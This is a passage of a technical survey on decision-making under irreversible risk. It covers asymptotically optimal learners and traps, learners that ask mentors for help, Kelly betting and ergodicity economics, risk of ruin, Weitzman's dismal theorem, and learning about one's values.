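One response is to ask less of the learner. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, require only that an agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it then is. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to time $t$, $V^{*}(h_t)$ the most reward that any policy could expect from then on, and $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ what the agent's own policy $\pi$ can expect. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

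$$V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \to 0$$

in every environment of some large class, usually all those that a computer could simulate. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time, which allows it to go on making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

This standard doesn't penalize an agent for past disasters. Both values are measured from the present, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap still counts as optimal because nothing could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it unavoidable for learners in environments with traps.

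They also proved that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, then built one that meets it by randomising. It is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and its chance of exploring falls to zero without exploration ever ceasing. (An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at time $t$ behaves like this.)

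A year later, the same three researchers worked out the consequences of such persistence in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). They assume that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps passing a button forever but presses it only 20 times. Some computable environment matches the real one until the 21st press and gives maximal reward ever after. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would behave the same way in both and never collect that reward. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is.

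So the agent has to press the button infinitely often. It also has to try every computable course of action of finite length infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

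The only other outcome the theorem allows is that the agent loses access to anything that could destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, but argue that a capable agent in the real world could lose access to everything that could destroy it only by losing much of its power to act. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

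The argument assumes that the agent must do well even in an environment where the thousandth press of the button opens paradise. An expected-utility maximiser can assign that environment a tiny probability and leave the button alone. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, is such a maximiser. Hutter once conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it isn't, because it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and earning in a principled way. The 2020 theorem makes stopping look more sensible, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

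In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to its having already come at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that the date will never come, and another trial is worth at most 0.46. It therefore stops trying the second action, and if the date happens to be step 200, it will get half the reward it could have had from then on.

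### A prior that forbids exploration

Whether it is sensible to give up exploration depends on the agent's prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a prior under which an agent may never explore. They start with any policy that a computer could carry out, however poor, and an ordinary prior over all computable environments. To this prior they add a hell environment, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The hell environment gets a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is small.

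While the agent obeys the policy, both parts of this mixture make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can shift probability from one to the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell. Departing from the policy is worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon$$

and the agent therefore obeys for as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell can bind the agent to any ideology whatever. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, and the policy gets every third one right. The agent will keep to it and earn 1/3 on average, though guessing at random would earn 1/2.

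This agent updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected reward at every step. For every action outside the policy, it is in the same situation as the agent with $p = 0.15$. Leike and Hutter show that the problem can affect Bayesian learners in general, not only AIXI. One exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead, because its choices don't depend on what might happen later. They regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, but report that the most notable attempt to define a natural prior failed.

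They also don't think that forced exploration is clearly the cure. Adding it can make an agent weakly asymptotically optimal, but they object that the agent must then take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Recoverable errors and prior knowledge

A learner needs a substitute for evidence it can't safely collect. Most of the theory avoids this need by assuming that no error is permanent. The assumption may be that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that someone returns it to the start at regular intervals. A less obvious version of the assumption is to compare the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier errors, as asymptotic optimality does.

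These assumptions suit a board game or a simulation. Kosoy observes that learners designed under them eventually enter every trap they encounter if they explore at random. That is unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical operation when a simulation cannot reproduce every detail of the real task. Cohen and colleagues add that wrong assumptions about reversibility can do more harm than most other wrong assumptions. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse under another, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail completely when some are not.

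Other researchers give the learner enough knowledge to stay out of traps. Some tell it exactly which actions are forbidden, while others give it one policy known to be safe and periodically return it to the start. Kosoy points out that for any task a person can already do, somebody has the necessary knowledge. But much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so it may be easier to let the learner ask.

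### Asking an advisor

In Kosoy's model, the learner can either act or let an advisor act in its place while it watches. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state must take a best long-run action with at least some small probability. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

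The algorithm works in short intervals. At the start of each, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the algorithm takes it; otherwise it delegates to the advisor. After each step, it updates its probabilities and drops any hypothesis whose probability becomes very low.

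An advisor like this supplies the evidence that was missing in the trap example. Suppose that each time the agent delegates, the advisor takes the untried act with probability 0.2 if it is good, and never if it is fatal. If he takes it once, the agent knows the act is good. If he has not taken it after 20 delegations, an agent that began at $p = 0.15$ now puts the probability that the act is fatal at about 94 per cent, without having tried it.

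Kosoy measures the horizon, roughly the number of periods that matter to the agent, by $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations (requests for help) grows like its 1/4 power. Leaving out constants, the regret bound is 1,000 with 10 delegations for a horizon of 10,000 periods, and a million with 100 delegations for a horizon of 100 million. The bound on average loss per period therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and delegations become very rare. The constants can be large, though, and the worst-case bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters in advance for a particular discount factor.

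The learner can end up performing much better than its advisor. For example, in a bandit without traps, even an advisor who pulls levers at random meets both conditions, and an agent that always delegated to him would never improve.

Cohen and colleagues' own proposal, an agent called Mentee, drops the restriction to finitely many states. It hands decisions to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of deferring falls to zero, but the theorem doesn't bound its losses along the way. Cohen and colleagues also explain why it might be safer for a learner to watch a mentor act than to act itself and rely on the mentor to step in. People avoid some dangerous sequences of actions simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise the danger if a machine began one.

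### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

A learner in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it needs to be able to apply advice about one situation to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can apply advice to similar situations and has a mentor who can avoid catastrophe with certainty. The paper shows that, without further restrictions on the mentor's policy, in the worst case the learner must either keep asking for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

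Plaut and his co-authors obtained a positive result in 2025 by restricting the mentor's policy. Their learner faces an environment with traps and infinitely many possible states, and it is never reset to the start. It never observes its rewards, but at each step it may ask the mentor to show what he would do. Regret is measured against the mentor's policy, followed from the same starting point, so a learner that enters hell while the mentor goes to heaven has a regret of $T-1$.

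The proof needs several assumptions. The learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and this class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. In the main version, the environment also may not concentrate its states too sharply on particular points. Each state is a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, and what the mentor does in one state must be nearly as good in a nearby one. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. For the probabilities of what happens next, it takes the form

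$$\big\| P(s, \pi^m(s)) - P(s, \pi^m(s')) \big\| \le L\,\| s - s' \|$$

where $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $L$ is a constant. The left side is the difference between doing what the mentor would do in $s$ and copying what he did in $s'$. The learner doesn't have to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from those it has already asked about.

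At each step the learner predicts what the mentor would do. If it has previously asked for help in a nearby state and seen the mentor take that action there, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions. Both its regret and its number of questions grow, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor in the regret, no faster than

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

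The exponent is below 1, so both are sublinear, which means the learner approaches the mentor's performance and asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with traps and infinitely many states.

The exponent is very close to 1 when there are many dimensions. The table shows what the rate implies without the other factors.

| Dimensions of the state space | Exponent | Rate as a share of $T$ after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10 per cent |
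|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

The learner has to ask about points spread throughout the space, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 2012, Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent for learners who can recover from every mistake, which suggests that the slow rate comes from the size of the space and not from the traps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It learns slowly, and it needs heavy computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to build. They suggest that collecting examples beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions.

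Their guarantee is also limited by the quality of the mentor, since a learner that follows the mentor into a trap has no regret. Kosoy's learner can outperform a mediocre advisor, as long as the advisor is safe.

### Expected utility and worst-case guarantees

None of these results shows that an agent with a definite $p$ chooses wrongly by following expected utility. Every decision rule fails in the Heaven or Hell problem, because success requires a good result in every environment. An expected-utility maximiser aims for the best average result under its prior, so it can still do badly in some environments. This is true even of bandits without traps, where the 2019 survey finds that other designs beat the Bayes-optimal one in some scenarios. Someone who accepted that $p$ was 0.05 and still refused the gamble would be rejecting expected-utility theory itself, but learning theorists usually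 object that nobody could know $p$.

Their guarantees also depend on assumptions. Kosoy's learner needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and Kosoy's main bound is an average over a uniform prior on that list. Plaut and colleagues need a trustworthy mentor and a sound measure of similarity. These assumptions exclude the environments in which the learner would be helpless, much as a prior does by giving them little weight. They have a practical advantage, though, because someone can check a mentor's record before the learner acts, whereas no observation gives evidence about $p$.

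Expected utility often favours asking as well. If an advisor could tell the agent in the trap example whether the untried act was fatal, the agent could expect $1 - 0.1p$ per period. The advice would raise its expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.985 at $p = 0.15$, and from 0.95 to 0.995 at $p = 0.05$. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by less than 0.085 per period in the first case, or 0.045 in the second.

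The two approaches lead to different actions when the agent is overconfident. At $p = 0.001$ the advice is worth 0.0009 per period, so if asking reduces the agent's payoff by more than that, it will act without asking. If its confidence is misplaced, its own calculation won't reveal the error in time. Plaut and colleagues' learner asks whenever a situation is unfamiliar, whatever the odds seem to be. That rule can waste the mentor's time, but it protects people who have to rely on an agent whose prior they cannot check.

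## Ruin, repeated gambles and unbounded losses

A learner that enters a trap loses its future in one step, but someone who repeatedly takes the same risk can lose everything gradually, even if each bet is favourable on average. The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators, who call their programme ergodicity economics, conclude that expected values mislead anyone who lives through a single sequence of events. They call a quantity ergodic if its average across many parallel copies equals its average over a long time in one copy, which is usually not true of wealth.

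### A favourable bet that loses money

Their standard example is a fair coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50 per cent on heads and cuts it by 40 per cent on tails. The average factor per round and the typical factor per round are

$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{1.5\times 0.6}\approx 0.949$$

Expected wealth therefore grows by 5 per cent a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, leave the gambler with nine tenths of what she had, so her typical wealth shrinks by about 5.1 per cent a round. If she starts with $1,000, her expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $131,500, but the median and most likely result is about $5, and she has only a 14 per cent chance of finishing ahead. Over 90 per cent of the expected wealth comes from sequences with at least 65 heads, which fewer than one gambler in 500 will see.

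Peters and Adamou argue in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018, revised September 2026) that the mean describes an infinite group of gamblers to which no individual has access. They propose that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their own wealth instead.

To apply this advice, a gambler has to know whether her gains and losses compound when the bet is repeated. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, compare the compounding game with one in which she wins 50 cents or loses 40 cents each round, regardless of her wealth. Her expected gain is then 5 cents a round, and her own average gain per round approaches that figure as she keeps playing. Expected wealth is therefore a good guide to this game but a bad guide to the compounding one. Peters and Gell-Mann criticise a well-known textbook for advising readers to repeat any game with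 a favourable expected value, without distinguishing between the two kinds of game.

### The Kelly stake

The gambler can do better by risking only part of her wealth. If she stakes a fraction $f$ each round, her long-run growth rate is

$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.5(1-0.4f)=0.4(1+0.5f)$, so $f=0.25$. This quarter of her wealth is called the Kelly stake after John Kelly, who derived the rule in 1956. At that stake, each round multiplies her wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and her typical wealth grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. If she stakes exactly half, her typical wealth stays the same, and if she stakes more, it shrinks.

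The Kelly stake maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it also maximises expected utility for someone with logarithmic utility, the function Bernoulli used in the eighteenth century. Peters suggested in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that Bernoulli had unwittingly replaced average winnings with growth over time. Bernoulli didn't give that argument himself, and he also accepted a square-root utility function, which doesn't represent growth over time when bets compound.

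The coin game is therefore an objection to maximising expected wealth. The table shows what four gamblers would do if each maximised expected utility and could stake any amount up to her entire wealth.

| Utility of wealth $w$ | Share staked each round | Mean factor after 100 rounds | Median factor after 100 rounds | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | all | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
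| $\sqrt{w}$ | 1/2 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| $\ln w$ | 1/4 | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| $-1/w$ | about 1/8 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% |

Only the first gambler, whose expected utility is the same as her expected wealth, ruins herself. Peters and Adamou claim that expected-utility maximisers are guaranteed to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the way their wealth evolves. The last gambler is a counterexample, since her wealth typically grows by about 0.5 per cent a round. Still, like the first two, she will almost certainly end up poorer than the Kelly gambler if they all play for long enough.

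### Why a long horizon does not force logarithmic utility

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, argued that a long horizon is not enough reason for everyone to adopt the Kelly stake. He accepted that the Kelly gambler almost certainly finishes richer, but denied that this makes her strategy best, or even nearly best, for people with other utility functions.

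After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly gambler has about a 96 per cent chance of being richer than the gambler whose utility is $\sqrt{w}$. Yet the second gambler's own plan multiplies her expected utility by about 500, while the Kelly stake would multiply it by about 106. In the few cases where she comes out ahead, her lead is large enough to outweigh all the other cases, and a longer game widens the gap in expected utility. The objection that she cares too much about those rare fortunes is a criticism of her utility function, and the length of the game doesn't support it.

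Kelly betting can also lead to large losses. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends its use in practice but agrees with Samuelson on the theory. He describes a simulation in which an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the amount staked. Over 1,000 repetitions, the Kelly investor's median final wealth was about $17,000, and in 166 of them she finished with more than 100 times her starting wealth. In the worst repetition she finished with $18. An investor staking half as much had a median of about $8,000 and a worst result of $145.

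Samuelson had also warned against assuming that repetition makes risk disappear. His *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) proved that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth she might reach cannot consistently accept a long series of such bets. Few people have such preferences, though, and Ross (1999) showed that accepting long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and quite common.

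### What is left of the ergodicity objection

Peters also makes a more basic objection, that nobody ever receives an expected utility. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that nobody needs to receive it, because expected utility is a way to rank options, even in a choice that will never be repeated. The well-known justifications of the theory, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't involve parallel worlds or averages over time.

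They add a counterexample to growth maximisation. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving her with a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten with probability 0.9999 each round, and otherwise divides it by $10^{200{,}000}$. B gives her $10 million with a probability above 99.9 per cent, but A has the higher average growth rate. Peters and Gell-Mann could answer that three rounds are too few, since they say their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles, but they would then have no advice for many important decisions. The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which values B below A for the same reason, but an expected-utility theorist can choose another function.

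The two approaches may be closer than the dispute suggests. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) studies a gambler who makes a limited number of bets and wants to reach a target return with a given probability. Her best strategy lies between betting according to the true probabilities, as Kelly advised, and matching the bookmaker's odds. The paper shows that an expected-utility maximiser with constant relative risk aversion would use the same strategy, so choosing a probability of success amounts to choosing a degree of risk aversion.

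Ergodicity economics adds an empirical hypothesis, that people take different risks when their gains compound than when they add up. The experiment *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that participants' utility changed from roughly linear in an additive game to roughly logarithmic in a multiplicative one. Doctor and colleagues, who examined an early version, objected that participants were paid only at the end, based on ten rounds chosen at random from 312, and that payments were restricted to a fixed range. The compounding game was also harder to understand, which could by itself have made people more cautious. Even if the effect is real, it is evidence only about how people behave. *On The Independence Axiom* treats growth maximisation as a principled rejection of that axiom, but someone who maximises expected log wealth in every situation satisfies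 it.

### Algorithms that maximise expected return

The distinction between expected wealth and expected utility has practical consequences in reinforcement learning, where designers usually train an algorithm to maximise its expected total reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version of the coin game in which the agent chooses how much of its wealth to invest. Investing everything maximises expected return, but all ten randomly selected agents that followed this policy ended with almost nothing. Researchers also trained PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on the game. Its agents lost less, but they still finished with less wealth than they started with.

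The designer can fix this game by changing the reward. If each round's reward is the change in the logarithm of the agent's wealth, the rewards add up to the total change in log wealth, and maximising their expected sum leads to the Kelly stake. Choosing a reward is harder when nobody knows how gains compound. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, have the algorithm maximise a weighted average of expected return and an estimate of long-run growth. They estimate growth by adding up the rewards in a moving window of $N$ steps and taking the $N$-th root of the total, with its sign preserved. The method did better than conventional ones in their simulations. Their theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent ruin.

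### Repeated exposure to ruin

A gambler who stakes a fraction of her wealth always has something left to bet with. If each round instead carries a 1 per cent chance of a loss that ends the game, her chance of surviving 100 rounds is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

and her chance of surviving 300 is about 5 per cent.

Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that earns 90 points for a delivery by a direct route and 80 by a safe one. Each direct trip carries a 1 per cent chance that someone in a crowd will destroy the robot. The direct route looks better because it averages about 89 points per trip, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

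This differs from the coin game because maximising the expected total already leads to sensible choices here. If the robot has to keep to one route, the safe one has the higher expected total for 23 trips or more. If it can switch, under sequential planning it takes the safe route until 11 trips remain and the direct route after that, when few future trips are at stake. The mistake was to compare the routes one trip at a time, which ignores later opportunities, much as the now-or-never rule does.

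In 2014, Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors defended a precautionary principle based on the risk of ruin. They argued that if an activity could cause irreversible harm that spreads worldwide, repeating it enough times turns even a tiny risk into a near certainty, so no ordinary benefit can justify the activity. They applied the argument to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they thought the damage from reactor accidents stayed local.

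The arithmetic holds only if the risk does not fall too quickly. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every round, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent. The risk might fall like this if people learn to use a technology safely, or if surviving the first uses shows that it was never dangerous. The argument also gives no guidance when refusing the activity carries a risk of ruin too. In that case every course ends in ruin if it continues for long enough, so all of them rank equally under a criterion based only on the infinite long run. But a decision-maker facing a risk of one in 1,000 per round can expect to last ten times as long as one facing one in 100.

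An expected-value maximiser may not need a special principle to be careful. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) gives a sequential planner rewards proportional to its gains and losses, so it has no aversion to risk as such. If its resources fall to zero, it enters a trap. In one case, a safe act adds 1 unit, while a risky act adds 24 with probability 0.65 and removes 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The planner still takes the safe act when it has 30 units or fewer, because a single loss would put it in the trap, and takes the risky act when it has more.

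The same planner becomes reckless when its prospects are poor. In another case the safe act removes 16 units every time, and the risky act removes 18 on average but has a 40 per cent chance of adding 30. Near catastrophe the planner takes the risky act, because the safe act still leads to ruin, though more slowly, and a win would postpone it. It did so in all 69 declining environments that Chen tested.

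Chen's result weakens the claim that expected-value reasoning ignores ruin, but it doesn't show that an expected-value planner will be as careful as Taleb and his co-authors want. Chen's planner discounts the future, knows all the probabilities and accepts some risk once it is far enough from ruin. Taleb and his co-authors were mainly concerned with new technologies whose risks nobody can estimate well. In those cases, they object to the estimates used in the expected-value calculation.

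A threshold for ruin can also move an investor's best stake away from the Kelly stake. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who maximises expected log wealth but has to stop if her wealth falls to a certain level, and is then left with even less. When wealth changes continuously, her best fixed stake is always below the Kelly stake if she could reach the threshold in the time available. An observer who didn't know about the threshold would think she was unusually risk-averse. When wealth moves in jumps, a mild penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose she has 105, must stop at 100 and is then left with 90. If a bet would have taken her down to 82, someone else bears 8 of the loss, so she may stake more than the Kelly stake.

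### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far the worst outcome has had a finite value. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem, in which limited knowledge makes the expected loss infinite. He applied it mainly to climate change.

Let $C$ be future consumption relative to today's, and let utility have constant relative risk aversion $\eta$:

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}, \qquad u'(C)=C^{-\eta}$$

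The second expression, marginal utility, is the value of a little more consumption. When $\eta=2$, an extra unit is worth four times as much to a society whose consumption has halved. Weitzman asked how much present consumption society should give up for one more unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. Apart from a discount factor, the answer is the expected value of $C^{-\eta}$. Writing $Y$ for the logarithm of $C$, this is

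$$\mathbb{E}\big[C^{-\eta}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta Y}\big]$$

If $Y$ follows a normal distribution with a known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{-\eta Y}$ is $e^{-\eta\mu+\eta^2\sigma^2/2}$. This is finite because the probability of very low consumption falls faster than the value of avoiding it rises.

However, society has to estimate $\sigma$ from a limited number of past observations, and its true value may be larger than they suggest. With a standard prior that expresses little initial knowledge of $\sigma$, averaging over its possible values turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. This has fat tails, so the probability of an extreme result falls only as a power of its size. For a large fall $y$ in log consumption, the probability density is roughly proportional to $y^{-(k+1)}$, where $k$ increases with the number of observations.

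The importance of such a fall is $e^{\eta y}$, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power:

$$\int^{\infty} e^{\eta y}\,y^{-(k+1)}\,dy=\infty$$

More data raise $k$, but no finite amount of data makes the integral finite. If $\eta$ is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity, by the same reasoning. A planner then can't use expected utility to choose between two climate policies that both leave a fat tail, because both score minus infinity.

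The infinity comes from extraordinarily bad outcomes. Suppose $\eta=2$, $k=10$ and the scale of the distribution is 0.1, so that errors of about 10 per cent are common. If consumption cannot fall below a millionth of its central level, an extra unit of future consumption is worth only about 3 per cent more than it would be without uncertainty. If the limit is a trillionth, the extra unit is worth about 5,800 times as much as it would be without uncertainty. People would starve long before consumption reached either limit. Weitzman set a lower limit on consumption, related it to the value that people place on survival, and argued that the results of cost-benefit analysis could depend heavily on this limit. He did not conclude that society should spend all its income on preventing climate change.

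### Bounded utility and capped losses

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions: the tail must be fat enough, and marginal utility must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of losing all consumption, whatever the cause, and no society does this.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit saved does not imply that society should save everything. If that unit is certain to arrive, consumption can no longer fall to zero, so the next unit has a finite value. This answers the mathematical problem well, but it is hard to think of a store of consumption that would be certain to survive the catastrophe.

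Antony Millner noted that economists use utility functions with constant relative risk aversion partly for convenience, and that their evidence about these functions comes from people with ordinary levels of consumption. They therefore have little reason to trust them near zero consumption. A function that behaves similarly in the ordinary range but stays finite at zero removes the infinite expected loss.

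One such function is $-1/(C+m)$, where $m$ is a small positive number. With $m=0.01$, society would give up half its consumption to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. With $m=0.0001$, it would make the same sacrifice to avoid a 0.01 per cent chance. The two functions are almost identical at normal levels of consumption, so we can hardly tell from everyday choices which is right. The planner now gets a finite answer, but it depends on $m$, for which she has little evidence.

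Once the loss has a limit, the shape of the tail also matters less than the theorem suggests. Robert Pindyck showed in 2011 that when marginal utility has a ceiling, a thin-tailed distribution can justify a larger sacrifice than a fat-tailed one. The chance of severe but ordinary losses may matter more than the extreme tail.

A more general argument supports bounded utility, meaning utility with both a fixed ceiling and a fixed floor. In the St Petersburg game, the prize doubles each time a coin lands heads, and its expected value is infinite. Logarithmic utility makes the value of this game finite, but larger prizes make it infinite again. For any utility function without a ceiling, one can choose prizes with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize then adds 1 to expected utility, so expected utility is infinite. Karl Menger used an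 argument of this kind in 1934 to conclude that utility must be bounded. Peters and Gell-Mann reject his conclusion, partly because it would rule out both linear and logarithmic utility, which they interpret as measures of growth.

One can also keep unbounded utility and deny that anyone could offer such a game. That reply works less well against Weitzman, whose fat tail comes from ordinary statistical uncertainty. Bounded utility handles both cases, but a person whose utility is near its floor hardly cares whether a disaster becomes ten times worse. This is unobjectionable if consumption is already zero, but harder to accept if utility reaches its floor at a million deaths and the choice is whether to risk ten million.

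### Learning in time to change course

Weitzman's model has one decision and no chance to respond later. Nordhaus objected that a climate catastrophe would take decades to develop, and that governments could respond to the warning signs. In his simulations, a catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide, damage rose steeply with temperature, and governments failed to react.

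In 2015, David Kelly and Zhuo Tan modelled this learning and found that a planner learns the exact sensitivity of the climate slowly but can rule out the most extreme values fairly quickly, because these would soon produce visible warming. The fat tail therefore shrinks long before the remaining uncertainty does, which justifies less drastic emissions cuts at the start.

As with the polluted lake, the news helps only if it arrives while the government can still act on it. A planner who relies on learning therefore has to compare how soon the evidence will arrive with how soon the damage will become unavoidable, and she may be uncertain about both.

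## Choosing when values will change

In the earlier examples, the decision-makers learned about the world, but their goals stayed the same. When people revise their views about what matters, they may be learning about values they already had, which ordinary updating can handle, or their values may be changing. If their values change, they have one utility function before the change and another after it, and expected-utility theory has no rule for choosing between the two.

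We can distinguish learning from a change in values by how someone should react to a reliable forecast. Suppose a woman rates a job at 10 and learns that she will rate it at 4 after a year. If she thinks her later self will only know more about the job, she should lower her rating to 4 now. If she thinks the job will change what she wants, she can believe the forecast and still rate the job at 10 by her present values.

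### Learning about values that stay fixed

In the 1970s, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot modelled the first case as a person who uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about her own utility. Suppose a conservation job has a utility of 5 for her, while a police job has a utility of either 10 or 2, with equal probability. Without more information she should join the police, because that job's expected utility is 6. If a short trial would reveal the police job's utility before she chose, she could expect 7.5, because she would take the conservation job if the answer was 2. The trial is therefore worth up to 1.5, by the same kind of calculation the government made about the dam.

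She may also learn by thinking. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model someone who examines an option more closely before choosing it. She begins with an act $A$, such as taking a job, and a utility $U_0(A)$. On reflection she distinguishes two ways of doing it, perhaps specialising in fieldwork or in teaching, and gives them utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, which she can't predict exactly beforehand. London and Mohseni assume that she doesn't expect closer thought to make the job look better or worse on average:

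$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\big]$$

Here $q$ is the probability, after reflection, that she would do $A$ in the first way if she did it at all. They also assume that she sees some chance of the two versions differing in value. The larger of two different numbers is always greater than an average that gives weight to both, so if $A$ was her best option,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u_1,u_2\}\big]>U_0(A)$$

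and she can expect to gain by reflecting first. Suppose she rates the job at 10. There is an even chance that reflection will reveal two equally likely versions worth 12 and 8, and otherwise both will be worth 10. She can then expect 11. This is a counterpart to Good's theorem about free information.

Reflection takes time, so London and Mohseni also consider subtracting a fixed amount of value for each round. If the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, the person should keep reflecting as long as the next gain is at least that amount. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and 0.6 subtracted per round, she should reflect twice.

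The same process can help when someone's values conflict and she doesn't know how to weigh them. If she is torn between honesty and compassion, she may find a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than her alternative. It can also help two people who want the same thing. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so once they realise this, both can do better than if they cut the fruit in half.

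The theorem requires that she can choose between the versions she discovers. A prospective parent can distinguish between raising a shy child and raising an outgoing one, but can't choose which to have. The theorem shows that reflecting first has higher expected utility for someone who meets its conditions, which is a weaker claim than London and Mohseni's description of acting without this reflection as "strictly dominated". The first assumption excludes the job that she rates at 10 now and expects to rate at 4 later. London and Mohseni accept this limit because they are modelling people who work out more precisely what they already care about.

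### Experiences without a preview

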